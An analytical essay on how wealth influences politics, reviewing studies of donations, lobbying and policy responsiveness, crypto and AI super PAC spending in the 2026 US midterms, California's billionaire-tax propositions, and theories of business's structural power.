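The dead donors' own cheques were too small to explain this. Top donors typically supported between 13 and 25 candidates and gave each only a few thousand dollars. But after a death, other donors also gave less to the candidate, and outside groups bought fewer advertisements. The effect was stronger when the donor had been especially prominent. It seems that these donors had been recruiting support from their friends and associates, and that a recorded donation was often only a small part of their help. Tullock may have found so little money partly because much of this help is never recorded.

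But a newcomer cannot quickly buy a long-standing supporter with many friends, so the study does not imply that another $50 million would have saved Steyer's campaign in California.

### Who gets a meeting

Donors may meet politicians more often simply because they already agree with them. To separate the effect of donations from that of shared opinions, Kalla and Broockman (2016), in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, ran an experiment with CREDO Action, a liberal group that wanted Congress to pass a bill banning a chemical. In the summer of 2013, the group emailed the offices of 191 House members from one party who had not yet sponsored the bill and asked each office to meet with about a dozen local CREDO members, all of whom had donated to political campaigns.

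The two political scientists had sorted the offices into sets of three similar ones. In each set, one office chosen at random got an email describing the visitors as donors, and the other two got an email describing them as constituents. The emails were otherwise the same. The results were:

| Whom the visitors got to meet | Described as constituents | Described as donors |
|---|---|---|
| The member of Congress | 2.4% | 7.8% |
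| The member or the chief of staff | 2.4% | 12.5% |
| Any senior official in the office | 5.5% | 18.8% |
| Anyone at all | 43.3% | 48.4% |

Donors were only slightly more likely to get a meeting, but they met more important people. The second row comes from very few offices, about 8 out of 64 for the donors and 3 out of 127 for the constituents. Even so, chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time. The effect may well be bigger for a major donor, because the emails did not claim that the visitors had given to that politician. But Kalla and Broockman could not tell whether the meetings achieved anything. Only nine members later sponsored the bill, in equal proportions from the two groups, and it never came to a vote.

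People who want regular access usually hire a lobbyist, and many lobbyists once worked for the politicians they now approach. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (2012), by Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen, found that the revenue of lobbyists who had worked for a senator fell by about 24 per cent when that senator left office. The drop was larger when the senator had been senior or had sat on powerful committees. A senator's departure doesn't change what a lobbyist knows about policy, so clients were evidently paying a good deal for the connection.

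A later study by Marianne Bertrand, Matilde Bombardini and Francesco Trebbi found similar evidence. When politicians moved to committees that dealt with other subjects, lobbyists connected to them tended to switch subjects too. Neither study shows that the clients got what they paid for, because fees reflect what clients think a connection is worth, and clients can be wrong. The lobbyists in the earlier study also kept about three-quarters of their revenue after the senator left, so they must have been selling more than that connection.

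### What reaches a bill, and how members vote

Much of a legislator's work happens in committee, where few voters are watching. Richard Hall and Frank Wayman studied three House committees in *Buying Time* (1990) and found that, among members who already leaned an interest group's way, those who received more money from it worked harder on its behalf by attending, negotiating and drafting amendments. The money seems to have bought effort from supporters more than it converted opponents, although groups may also have given most to the supporters they expected to work hardest.

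The deaths of donors provide firmer evidence. After a top donor died, members of Congress voted more closely with their party, and their bills covered a narrower range of subjects. Battaglini and colleagues infer that donors had been adding their own concerns to the members' agendas. While the donor was alive, about half of the members sponsored a bill with provisions relevant to at least one of the donor's companies. After the death, roughly three-quarters of these members stopped. The three-quarters figure probably overstates the donors' influence, because members change subjects over the years anyway and a large company has an interest in many bills.

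Evidence that donations change recorded votes is much weaker. Ansolabehere and colleagues reviewed nearly 40 articles on Congress and found that, in three out of four cases, PAC donations either had no statistically significant effect or were associated with votes against the donor's wishes. They then ran their own test using the US Chamber of Commerce's scores for how often each House member voted its way between 1978 and 1994. In their simplest comparison, an extra $60,000 from corporate PACs was associated with a rise of at most 2 points on a 100-point scale, while replacing a Democrat with a Republican was associated with a rise of more than 30. When they compared each member's scores only with that member's own scores in other years, the effect of donations disappeared.

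A recorded vote is the most public thing a legislator does, and it comes at the end of the process. A donor who has already got a clause into a bill, or kept one out, may not care how each member votes on the final version. The studies of voting are therefore strong evidence against the idea that donors buy individual votes, but fairly weak evidence against donor influence in general.

Share prices rise when investors expect a political connection to be profitable, as Faccio found, so they can be used to estimate the combined value of all political favours, including hidden ones. Anthony Fowler, Haritz Garro and Jörg Spenkuch used this method to study nearly 19,000 American elections and nearly 3,000 companies, as they explain in a Cato Institute brief. They avoided the problem of likely winners by focusing on very close races, as Eggers and Hainmueller had done in Britain. Companies whose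 candidate barely won did no better on the stock market than companies whose candidate barely lost. The researchers could rule out an average gain of more than 0.3 per cent of a company's value.

A gain within that limit would matter little to investors but could still far exceed what a company donated. The median company in the study was worth about $1 billion and gave only $3,750 per election cycle, according to Kellogg Insight's *When Corporations Donate to Candidates, Are They Buying Influence?* (2017). A gain of 0.3 per cent would be $3 million, some 800 times the donation, so the researchers could have missed a very large return. Their results do show that donations have little effect on the value of a typical large company. The study also leaves out lobbying, as Spenkuch pointed out.

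Other studies using similar methods have reached different answers. Akey (2013), in *Valuing Changes in Political Networks*, looked at close special elections, which fill a seat between regular elections. Companies that had donated to the winners gained 1.7 to 6.8 per cent in value relative to those that had donated to the losers. Few other races happen on the same day as a special election, so it is easier to connect a price change with one result. But there are few special elections, and small samples tend to produce erratic estimates. *Campaign Finance Regulations and the Return on Investment from Contributions* reports that major decisions on what companies may give had no apparent effect on the share prices of the companies concerned. Fowler, Garro and Spenkuch's much larger sample is the better guide to the return on the average donation, though some donors may do far better than average.

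### Quiet and noisy politics

Money seems to have more influence in private meetings and committees than in public votes, and a theory from the political scientist Pepper Culpepper would explain why. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), he argued that business usually gets its way on issues most voters ignore and often loses once they pay attention. His main example was hostile takeover law in France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands. Company managers cared intensely about these rules, but hardly any voters did. Ministers had little to gain from mastering the subject, so managers could supply the expertise, sit on the working groups and shape the rules.

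Executive pay was different, because voters could understand it and got angry about it. A politician could then win votes by opposing the managers, and journalists and unions had a reason to learn the details. Technical knowledge and good connections help less in such a fight. Culpepper's account also suggests why lobbying may be a better use of money than advertising, which works by drawing attention.

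Research on politicians' friends offers some support for this. Do, Lee and colleagues, in *Power, Scrutiny, and Congressmen's Favoritism for Friends' Firm*, found that when a politician narrowly won a seat in Congress, companies connected to his former classmates lost 2.8 per cent of their value. They attribute this to scrutiny, because a member of Congress has more to lose from being caught doing favours than a politician in a less visible job. The result is surprising and somewhat at odds with Akey's, although classmates and donors are different kinds of connections.

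The theory is hard to test. An issue often becomes noisy because business has strong opponents, who might have won anyway. Researchers should therefore measure public attention before the decision, instead of calling an issue noisy because business lost. Business can also win a noisy fight if most voters agree with it.

Crypto companies' super PACs spent tens of millions of dollars on advertising in important races in 2024, but the ads avoided mentioning crypto, as Fortune (2024) reported. Members of Congress could still see what might happen to them if they crossed the industry, even though the ads looked like ordinary attacks to voters. When Sherrod Brown, an Ohio Democrat critical of crypto, lost his Senate seat that year, the industry's main super PAC, Fairshake, claimed credit.

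### Crypto and AI money in the 2026 midterms

Crypto and AI super PACs spent about $250 million on the congressional elections of 2026. Fairshake's spokesman said afterwards that it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, or about 92 per cent. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (Molly White, 2026) sorts Fairshake's races by how close they were. Fairshake won all 74 in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones, and about half of its $154.5 million went to candidates who lost. Its overall success rate was high because most of its candidates were going to win anyway.

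Both industries did badly in the general election on 3 November. White's *Election results* page listed sixteen races with crypto or AI money as competitive, meaning that forecasters rated them as toss-ups or only leaning towards one party. White (2026) reported in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* that, by the next morning, news organisations had called twelve of these and the industries' side had lost nine. It later lost Michigan's 4th District too, bringing its losses to at least ten of the sixteen. The largest defeat was in Ohio, where Brown won a Senate seat although crypto groups had spent $64 million to stop him. The biggest success was in Nebraska, where Fairshake spent almost $13.5 million and the Republican incumbent, Pete Ricketts, kept his seat.

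Culpepper's theory could explain some of this, but so could the national swing toward Democrats, who won control of Congress. White's *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (2026) reports that crypto groups had spent $170.5 million by election day, $125.5 million of it for Republicans. Almost any group that had backed that many Republicans in close races would have lost most of those races. The national swing could also explain Brown's defeat in 2024, a good year for Republicans, though Fairshake took credit for it. The two Ohio results are better evidence of the swing between the parties than of the effect of crypto money.

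Primaries are a better test, because candidates from the same party compete with one another and the national swing matters much less. Crypto groups spent $48.5 million in competitive primaries and runoffs, of which $30.8 million backed winners. That respectable record fits the idea that money matters more when voters know little about the candidates and have no party label to guide them. But the groups also lost some expensive primaries, including the Illinois Senate race, where they spent $10.3 million trying to stop Juliana Stratton. Wins and losses also can't show how many votes the money moved in any race, since Brown, for example, might have won Ohio by more without it.

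The AI industry's largest fight was in the June Democratic primary for New York's 12th Congressional District. One candidate, Alex Bores, was a state legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act, a New York law on AI safety. Leading the Future, a super PAC network that wants light national regulation in place of state laws, spent more than $8.1 million against him. Its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Public First, a network that wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic, spent about $15 million supporting him, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

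Bores came second, even though his side spent nearly twice as much. Leading the Future did not clearly win either, because the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (Axios, 2026) reports a claim by one critic of Leading the Future's campaign that the backlash carried Bores to within a few thousand votes of victory. That is a partisan's guess, and Public First's $15 million explains the close result at least as well. The contest shows that the AI industry had no single aim. When two groups of rich donors want different laws, each may spend mainly to offset the other's spending.

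After that primary the AI groups became more cautious. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated from official records that only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. Voters had become angry about data centres, the large buildings that house AI computers and use a lot of electricity, and rejected the centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures on 3 November. In South Carolina, Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the Republican Senate candidate Darline Graham. Her opponent called her "Data Center Darline" and won. Here the source of the money had itself become an issue, roughly as Culpepper would expect once people are paying attention.

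AI companies had done better with the executive branch, where getting an executive order means persuading one person rather than millions. In December 2025 the Trump administration ordered officials to sue states that regulate AI and to withhold federal money from them, a policy that industry lobbyists favoured, according to Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (2026). It is hard to know how much the lobbying contributed, since the administration already opposed most regulation of AI.

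### Propositions 40 and 42

California's billionaire tax is the hardest case for Culpepper's argument to explain. Few issues in 2026 drew more public attention, yet the billionaires won. They spent $378 million against the tax, Proposition 40, which failed by 52.8 to 47.2 per cent. They also spent $159 million supporting Proposition 42, a ban on future taxes on financial assets. Political Wire's *California Voters Pass Ban On Wealth Taxes* (2026) reports that the ban was ahead by 2.6 points with an estimated 96 per cent of votes counted. Passing the tax would have required fewer than three voters in a hundred to change sides, and defeating the ban about half as many. With margins this small, any of several causes could have been enough to decide the results.

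Opposition from well-known Democrats more likely explains the tax's defeat than the national swing, which favoured Democrats and should have helped the tax. Planned Parenthood had joined Newsom and the teachers' union against Proposition 40, which showed Democratic voters that they could reject it without betraying their party. The billionaires' money probably made these endorsements more widely known, but there is no sign that it bought them. If Newsom acted mainly because the state depends on billionaires' taxes, part of their success came from that dependence rather than from their campaign.

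It may be easier to persuade people to vote no, because opponents need only raise doubts about a proposal, while supporters have to defend every detail. In *The Populist Paradox* (1999), the political scientist Elisabeth Gerber found that business groups were much better at blocking ballot measures than at passing them. But in 2006 Stratmann compared parts of California that had seen different amounts of advertising about the same measures, and estimated that ads in favour moved at least as many votes as ads against.

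Proposition 42 counts against the simplest version of this explanation, because billionaires needed a yes vote and got one. But it asked voters to forbid new taxes, so a cautious voter could support it for the same reason they would oppose Proposition 40. The campaign also could not keep the issue quiet, so supporters avoided presenting it as a measure for billionaires. Unions of firefighters and police officers promoted it as a way to protect pensions and retirement accounts, according to Yu, Hwang and Kuang (2026), in *California billionaires faced down a tax and won new protections*.

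Californians may also just dislike new taxes. As the columnist Dan Walters (2026) points out in *California's election featured a big showdown over taxes*, they have often used ballot measures to reject or limit them. But in the same election they extended the existing tax on high incomes. Voters elsewhere went further. Voters in Washington upheld a 9.9 per cent tax on household income above $1 million, and voters in Colorado approved a new tax with higher rates for people with higher incomes. Spending on both campaigns was tiny compared with California's, as ABC News notes. This is what one would expect if $378 million made the difference in California, but the Washington and Colorado taxes were on income, and voters may find a tax on assets more alarming. Money and endorsements together probably defeated Proposition 40, but the evidence does not show whether either would have done so alone.

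### When money buys influence

Money is most useful to owners when an official can grant them something specific, such as a government contract, without many people noticing or minding. Brazilian public-works companies that donated to the ruling Workers' Party gained large contracts when their candidates narrowly won seats in Congress. American companies show no comparable gain, on average, from the candidates they support. According to the review by Battaglini and colleagues, lobbying in the United States can bring large returns to a single firm but not to a whole industry. A favour to one firm may need only a clause in a bill, whereas a favour to an industry is more likely to provoke opposition from customers, rivals and other industries.

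Political spending also depends on how the stakes are divided among owners. When a law would benefit a thousand companies a little, each would rather let the others pay for the campaign, which may be part of the answer to Tullock. Proposition 40 would instead have cost a few people enormous sums. Someone with a $100 billion fortune would have owed $5 billion, which is reason enough to finance most of a campaign alone. Fortunes of that size also make it easier for the rich to act together, because few of them have to agree.

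Money also has more effect when nobody is spending on the other side, when the politician already leans the donor's way, and when voters have no firm opinion. Even then, donors usually also need something they cannot quickly buy, such as a trusted ally or an old friendship with a senator. Californian billionaires had the governor and several unions on their side in November, while the crypto industry's candidate in Ohio had $64 million but faced a hostile electorate.

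## Whether policy follows the preferences of the rich

Studies of donations and lobbying can miss influence that leaves no record, such as a quiet favour or an official's fear of losing investment. Some political scientists therefore compare what people at different incomes want with what their government later does instead. If policy follows the wishes of the rich more closely than those of everyone else, the rich have some advantage, whatever its source.

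### How to measure responsiveness

The best-known American data come from the political scientist Martin Gilens, who collected survey questions asking whether people favoured or opposed a specific change in federal policy. After he dropped questions about changes that the government had made only in part, 1,779 remained, dating from 1981 to 2002.

Surveys divide incomes into different brackets, so Gilens had to put the answers on a common scale. For each question he estimated the share of people in favour at the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of income. (Someone at the 90th percentile has a higher income than 90 per cent of the population.) He then recorded whether the change happened within four years of the survey. The last step was a regression, a statistical method that estimates how one quantity varies with another. In simplified form:

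chance of adoption = α + β × support

Political scientists usually call β responsiveness. If β is zero, a proposal has the same chance of adoption whether 10 or 90 per cent of a group wants it. The constant α covers whatever makes adoption easier or harder at every level of support, such as the difficulty of getting a bill through Congress.

Gilens and Benjamin Page used these data in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). They treated the 50th percentile as average citizens and the 90th as the economic elite, and added the positions of 43 large interest groups. A higher coefficient in this table means that adoption depended more on what the group wanted:

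| Whose preferences | Coefficient when tested alone | Coefficient when tested together |
|---|---|---|
| Middle income (50th percentile) | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Affluent (90th percentile) | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

Each group looks influential when analysed alone. When a single regression includes all three, estimating each group's effect while holding the others fixed, the influence of middle-income people almost vanishes. Gilens and Page estimated that a proposed policy change had about an 18 per cent chance of adoption when a fifth of the affluent supported it, and about 45 per cent when four-fifths did. Newspapers announced that the United States was an oligarchy, but Gilens and Page had not drawn that conclusion.

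Bashir (2015) reanalysed the data and found that even changes supported by at least 80 per cent of the affluent happened only 52 per cent of the time. All three sets of preferences together explained about 7 per cent of the variation in outcomes, so the model leaves out most of what determines whether a proposal is adopted.

### Why only disagreements are informative

If most rich people and most middle-income people are on the same side on 90 of 100 proposals and on opposite sides on the other ten, a government that obeys only the rich will give them what they want 100 times and the middle what it wants 90 times. A government that obeys only the middle will reverse those figures. In either case, the ignored group could conclude from its 90 per cent success rate that it had plenty of influence. To tell the two governments apart, a researcher has to see who wins on the ten disputed proposals.

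The real data resemble this example. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, in *When do the Rich Win?*, found that majorities of the affluent and the middle agreed on 1,594 of the 1,779 proposals, or 89.6 per cent. This is how the other 185 turned out:

| | Middle in favour, rich against | Rich in favour, middle against |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals | 78 | 107 |
| Adopted | 20 (26%) | 40 (37%) |
| Not adopted | 58 | 67 |

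A group wins when a proposal it favours passes or one it opposes fails. By this measure, the rich won 98 of the disputes, or 53 per cent, and the middle won 87. This nearly even split contradicts Gilens and Page's statement that citizens "generally lose" when they disagree with economic elites.

The near-even split hides a small advantage for the rich, because the middle was more often defending existing policy and most proposals fail. If the government had ignored both groups and adopted the same 32 per cent of proposals whoever wanted them, the middle would have won about 98 disputes and the rich about 87, the reverse of what happened. The rich therefore won about 11 more disputes in 22 years than they would have by chance. The difference between the adoption rates, 26 per cent for proposals only the middle wanted and 37 per cent for those only the rich wanted, is only on the edge of statistical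 significance. Some of the difference may also come from double counting, since Bashir found at least nine questions about NAFTA, the trade agreement with Canada and Mexico, each counted as a separate victory for the rich.

The poor did worse. When majorities of the poor and the middle supported a proposal that the rich opposed, it passed 20.4 per cent of the time, slightly less often than proposals that no group wanted. When only the rich were in favour, 38.5 per cent of proposals passed, almost as many as when all three groups were in favour. These figures rest on 54 and 91 proposals respectively, but they fit Gilens's account better than the results for disagreements between the middle and the rich do.

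Policy sometimes moved to the left when the rich won. Branham and colleagues found that the rich got 15 conservative changes and 8 liberal ones that the middle class opposed. One of the liberal changes was wider access to the abortion pill RU-486.

Peter Enns, a political scientist at Cornell, thinks that even some of the apparent disagreements matter little. In a hypothetical example from *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* (2015), 72 per cent of the middle and 60 per cent of the rich want more money for schools, while 52 per cent of the middle and 40 per cent of the rich want a higher minimum wage. Both groups put schools first, so a politician with time for only one bill would choose schools whichever group she listened to. But if she had time for both, she would face a conflict over the minimum wage, because most of the rich oppose the increase that most of the middle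 wants.

Gilens (2015), in *The Insufficiency of "Democracy by Coincidence"*, replied that people can get the policies they want without having any influence, if those who do have influence happen to want the same things. He had never denied that the middle often gets its way, but he found that the affluent were twice as likely as the middle to see the changes they strongly favoured adopted. Enns answered that this comparison covered about 5 per cent of the data, and that giving the middle equal success would have changed only about 20 outcomes between 1981 and 2004. Those 20 decisions could still matter a great deal if, as Gilens pointed out, they concerned subjects such as the minimum wage.

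Counting majorities also ignores how strongly each group leans. When majorities of both groups favoured a change, it passed 44 per cent of the time if support was stronger among the rich and 35 per cent if it was stronger among middle-income people. Differences in strength of support account for much of Gilens and Page's result.

### How far the regression can be trusted

Estimating the separate effects of two groups on policy is hard when they want nearly the same things. The preferences of affluent and middle-income people have a correlation of 0.94, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Gilens and Page thought survey error had inflated this figure and corrected it to 0.78.

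Bashir argued that even the corrected figure was too high for a reliable estimate. He simulated a country in which the middle had substantial influence, then applied Gilens and Page's method to it. In more than 20 per cent of trials, the method wrongly estimated the middle's influence as close to zero. Gilens replied that similar preferences make an estimate less precise but do not bias it, and that he had already allowed for the imprecision. He also found that Bashir had kept only about 5 per cent of his simulated data sets, and that the middle tended to look unusually weak in the ones he kept. When Gilens removed that filter and corrected a second flaw, the share of trials with false estimates near zero fell below 1 per cent. Gilens's argument is the stronger one on this point, but it does not affect Bashir's count of who won the disagreements.

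A newer and more damaging objection concerns a method that many later researchers copied from Gilens. He had also run separate regressions on proposals where support among the rich and another group differed by more than 10 percentage points. Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, showed that this method can make an influential group look powerless.

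A reader's comment on a 2026 post by the statistician Andrew Gelman, *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires…”?*, gives an example. Suppose 30 per cent of the poor and 70 per cent of the rich want one policy, and the figures are reversed for another. A government that weighs both groups equally is equally likely to adopt either policy. A researcher who looks only at these policies will see support among the poor rise from 30 to 70 per cent while the chance of adoption stays the same, and may conclude that the government ignores the poor. The same reasoning would show that it ignores the rich. Policies on which the groups disagree can reveal which group prevails, but if the chance of adoption stays the same as support among the poor rises, the two groups may have equal influence.

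Across 723 proposals in Gilens's data on which the 10th and 90th income percentiles clearly differed, adoption was almost unrelated to support from the poor (β = 0.02) but rose with support from the rich (β = 0.46). Enns split these proposals into those the rich liked more and those the poor liked more. Within each set, proposals with more support from the poor were more likely to be adopted. But the proposals the rich liked more passed more often overall and had less support from the poor. In the combined data, many adopted proposals therefore had low support from the poor and many failed ones had high support. This hid the relationship within each set, an example of Simpson's paradox. Once Enns allowed for the difference between the sets, β was 0.33 for the poor and 0.31 for the rich.

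Nobody can tell from these data which income group the government follows, or whether the poor have as much influence as the rich. When Enns simulated a government that listened only to the rich, a method that corrected for the paradox still wrongly credited the poor with influence, giving them a β of 0.31. It also credited the rich with influence when the simulated government listened only to the poor. Enns did find that policies are more likely to be adopted when more of the public as a whole supports them, even after allowing for the positions of business groups, so the government does not seem to ignore public opinion altogether.

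Even after Enns's correction, proposals that the rich liked more than the poor did were more likely to become law. Gelman told him that this sounded close to the original finding. Enns replied that it is not clearly an advantage for the rich. In 1986, 17 per cent of the affluent and 6 per cent of the poor supported a cut to Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people. A better chance of passing the cut would hardly have pleased the 83 per cent of the affluent who did not support it.

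When two proposals had equal support from the affluent, the one that the poor liked less was more likely to be adopted. If only the opinion of the affluent counted, the views of the poor should make no difference. Robert Erikson, another political scientist, has suggested that policies with more appeal to poorer people face a harder political environment, which could include organised business, very rich donors and politicians' own opinions. The preferences of the affluent may partly stand in for those of more powerful people.

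Party is another possible explanation. Lax, Phillips and Zelizer (2019), in *The Party or the Purse?*, studied 49 Senate votes between 2001 and 2015 and concluded that earlier work had overstated the influence of the affluent by neglecting partisanship. A senator who votes with his party's supporters will often please the rich people among them, without paying any attention to their incomes.

### Countries with less private money in politics

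American campaign finance doesn't seem to be the only reason policy favours the rich. In Norway, parties depend mainly on public money, unions are strong and incomes are fairly equal. Ruben Mathisen compared opinion on about 600 policy questions with what Norwegian governments did over roughly five decades, and found that policy still followed the preferences of the better-off more closely than those of the poor, especially on economic questions. Wouter Schakel found a similar pattern in the Netherlands.

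Mathisen, Schakel and several colleagues found that policy in Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden was less biased towards people with higher incomes under left-leaning governments, but the bias did not disappear. In *The Rich Have a Slight Edge*, Mikael Persson and Anders Sundell found a slight advantage for the rich across several dozen countries. These findings suggest that campaign donations cannot be the only cause. Politicians in most countries are well educated and well paid, and they may favour affluent people because they share their outlook.

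Enns's 2026 article makes the European results less secure. Enns lists Mathisen's Norwegian study and Schakel's Dutch one among those that followed Gilens in analysing only proposals with a clear gap in support between groups. He also criticises the method in the four-country comparison, which uses the size of the gap to predict adoption. In its simplest form, that method forces the estimates of the two groups' influence to be equal and opposite. The European data may not contain the pattern that produced Simpson's paradox in the American data, but researchers need to check.

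In an earlier review of about two dozen studies, Mads Elkjær and Michael Klitgaard found that most estimates showed policy following the affluent more than the poor, but the size of the difference depended heavily on how researchers set up their models. By contrast, research on who gains from taxes and benefits, which does not rely on matching survey answers to laws, suggests that fiscal policy in rich democracies largely serves the economic interests of the middle class. It also suggests that the rich have little influence over redistribution beyond what they get when parties that represent them are in government.

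In many democracies, policy probably follows the preferences of people with higher incomes somewhat more closely than those of other people. The evidence that governments ignore everyone else is much weaker.

### What the surveys leave out

Pollsters mostly ask about proposals already under discussion. If wealthy people can keep an idea from being taken seriously, no survey will include it and no researcher will count it as a defeat for its supporters. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz described this kind of power in 1962, in a reply to Dahl and other researchers who studied only open decisions. One of Gelman's readers suggested that a policy may need some support among the richest 1 per cent before it reaches the agenda. The very rich would then have been divided on every recorded dispute, and a roughly even split between winners and losers would reveal little about their power as a group.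 This is hard to test because it requires a list of policies that people would have wanted if anyone had proposed them.

California offers a partial way round the problem, because citizens can put their own proposals on the ballot. Eric Brunner, Stephen Ross and Ebonya Washington compared state legislators' votes on 77 issues with how residents of rich and poor neighbourhoods had voted on the same proposals. They did not find that poorer residents had less representation. Votes are also better evidence than survey answers, since people may tell a pollster that they want higher taxes on the rich and then vote against them. But putting a measure on the ballot takes money and organisation, so this method misses some issues too.

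The method also takes people's preferences as given. Wealthy people pay for advertising, think tanks and news organisations, which may shape some of what middle-income people want. A government that then did what the middle wanted would look responsive, even though the rich had helped to form that opinion. If this happened on a large scale, it could explain why income groups agree so closely. They could also agree because people take their opinions from their parties, or because most people judge policies by what seems good for the country and give little thought to their own incomes. Researchers would have to follow opinion before and after a campaign to separate these explanations.

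The most important group missing from the data is the economic elite. Gilens's "affluent" person is at the 90th percentile of income. In 2022 that meant an annual family income of just over $155,000, which Enns compares to the pay of two public school teachers in Bakersfield, California. Some donor networks expect their members to give more than that every year. Gilens and Page suspected that multimillionaires and billionaires had much of the influence they detected, but a national survey reaches far too few such people to measure their preferences.

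The very rich do seem to want different policies from the public. Page, Larry Bartels and Jason Seawright interviewed a small sample of wealthy people around Chicago for a study published in 2013. Only 40 per cent of them thought the minimum wage should be high enough to keep a full-time worker's family out of poverty, compared with 78 per cent of the public. Billionaires are even harder to study. Page, Seawright and Matthew Lacombe searched for public statements by the 100 richest Americans and found that most had said almost nothing about taxes or public pensions, although many had given money to political causes. Nobody can calculate how often billionaires get the policies they want without knowing their views on hundreds of separate issues.

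## How governments come to depend on owners without being lobbied

Campaign donations can't explain much of the apparent tilt towards the better-off in Norwegian policy. Another possible cause is that the Norwegian government, like almost every other, needs private companies to invest in the country. This need gives owners a kind of influence that political scientists call structural power, which an owner can have without contacting a minister.

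### Why officials worry about investment

The American sociologist Fred Block gave the best-known account of structural power in a 1977 essay, republished in Jacobin with a 2020 epilogue as *The Ruling Class Does Not Rule*. In his account, owners look after their own companies and rarely think about what the whole economy needs. Officials have to think about it, because they need a reasonable level of economic activity to stay in power. When activity falls, the government collects less tax and finds it harder to borrow, and people lose their jobs and blame whoever is in office. Private investors largely decide how much gets built and how many people find work, so a policy that frightens them can reduce tax revenue and officials' public support. Most officials foresee this and avoid such policies.

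Each company judges whether wages, taxes and the political climate make a new factory worth building, and Block called the sum of these judgments business confidence. If a thousand companies each postpone a factory for their own reasons, the government faces the same recession as if they had planned it together. Block therefore regarded donations and lobbying as "icing on the cake".

He traced what tends to happen when a left-wing government wins an election and attempts large reforms. Currency traders expect inflation and sell the country's currency. The government can reassure them by dropping its programme. If it presses on, companies raise prices to protect their profits, money leaves the country and the currency falls further. The government then imposes controls on prices, imports and the movement of money, which give companies still more reason not to invest. Unemployment rises and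 goods run short. By now the government must abandon its reforms or take over private firms, and it has usually not prepared its voters for that drastic a step. It loses power in an election or in parliament, or the army removes it.

Chile under Salvador Allende, which Block partly had in mind, is a poor test of his claim that nobody needs to conspire, because the United States government was working to undermine Allende. France is a better test. François Mitterrand won the presidency in 1981 on a programme of nationalisation and higher spending, devalued the franc three times in two years, and turned to austerity in 1983. He still had some choice, since he could have let the franc float and kept more of his programme.

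The political scientist Charles Lindblom made a similar argument in *Politics and Markets* (1977) and *The Market as Prison* (1982). In a market economy, a government cannot order a company to build a factory the way it can order a soldier to fight, so it has to offer inducements. Lindblom compared the market to a prison because reforms that business dislikes are punished automatically. Executives cut investment, jobs disappear, and the politicians lose office, even if the executives don't intend to punish anybody. Social Science Works, a German organisation that runs citizens' dialogues, sees this privileged position of business in Elon Musk's dealings with the social democratic government of Brandenburg, where Tesla opened a large factory.

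So structural power can produce policies that suit owners even when no owner holds office. Block points out that even Nelson Mandela had to reassure business that he would not pursue the radical reforms his party had long promised. An investigator who compared the aims of Mandela's ministers with those of South African owners might have found much agreement, and could easily have missed that the ministers had once wanted something else.

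Bond and share prices react within minutes, while cancelling a factory takes months. In IMD's *Welcome to the Gilded Cage* (2025), the sociologist Jerry Davis describes how Donald Trump imposed sweeping tariffs that year and kept them as share prices fell, but reversed course after the bond market weakened. That weakness threatened to make government borrowing more expensive, and Trump's adviser Kevin Hassett attributed the timing of the reversal to the bond market. Business leaders were also lobbying against the tariffs, so this case doesn't isolate the effect of structural power, though they had been complaining for some time before Trump gave way.

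A theory that officials depend on owners can become impossible to disprove if every case of officials defying owners is called exceptional. Block reduced this danger by listing the exceptions: major wars, deep depressions and post-war reconstruction. In a depression, investors have already stopped investing, so officials have less to fear from them. Franklin Roosevelt could therefore choose a neighbour, Henry Morgenthau, to run the Treasury instead of someone from the financial industry, and could take the United States off the gold standard. Rich people would normally have moved their money abroad, but in 1933 few other countries looked safer. Block thought owners regain their veto as the economy recovers.

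In his 2020 epilogue, Block expected the pandemic to give a Democratic government a similar opening. Joe Biden's main climate law, the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, relied heavily on tax credits for private investors, which is closer to what Block's theory predicts for normal times. The economy had recovered quickly by then, which could explain the modest result, but the Democrats' tiny Senate majority explains it at least as well.

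### Which taxes escape the constraint

If Block is right, a government might seem unable to take much from owners without losing their investment. *Structural Dependence of the State on Capital* (Przeworski and Wallerstein, 1988) tests that reasoning with a formal model of wage earners, owners, and a government that sets taxes and transfers. In the model, owners divide their profits between investment and consumption in whatever way benefits them most.

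The result depends on what the government taxes. An ordinary tax on profits lowers the reward for investing, so owners invest less. A tax on only the profit that owners take out for themselves leaves that reward unchanged. If an owner has $100 of profit, the tax rate is 50 per cent and investments return 8 per cent a year, she can take the money out today and keep $50, or invest all $100, take out $108 a year later and keep $54. Waiting earns her 8 per cent, the same as with no tax. For each dollar of profit, with a return r and a tax rate t, she compares 1 − t today with (1 + r)(1 − t) next year, and the tax cancels out.

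Przeworski and Wallerstein concluded that, with suitable taxes and transfers, virtually any division of consumption between workers and owners is compatible with continued private investment. In that sense, they found the theory of structural dependence false.

But they also found that the argument holds when owners expect a tax rise. If the tax rate is 20 per cent today and everyone expects 50 per cent next year, the same owner can keep $80 now or $54 later, so she takes the money out. A reform that would do no harm once in force can still reduce investment between the election and the day the law takes effect, when bad economic news would hurt a new government most. Block's scenario begins the same way. Ministers could raise the tax without warning, but owners might then expect more surprises.

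Seven years later, in *Capital Taxation with Open Borders*, the same two political scientists considered owners who can send their money abroad (Wallerstein and Przeworski 1995). They found that mobility tightens the constraint on governments only when investors expect taxes to rise. As long as rates are stable, a government can tax uninvested profits heavily without driving investment away. They therefore doubted that growing capital mobility explained the tax cuts of the previous fifteen years.

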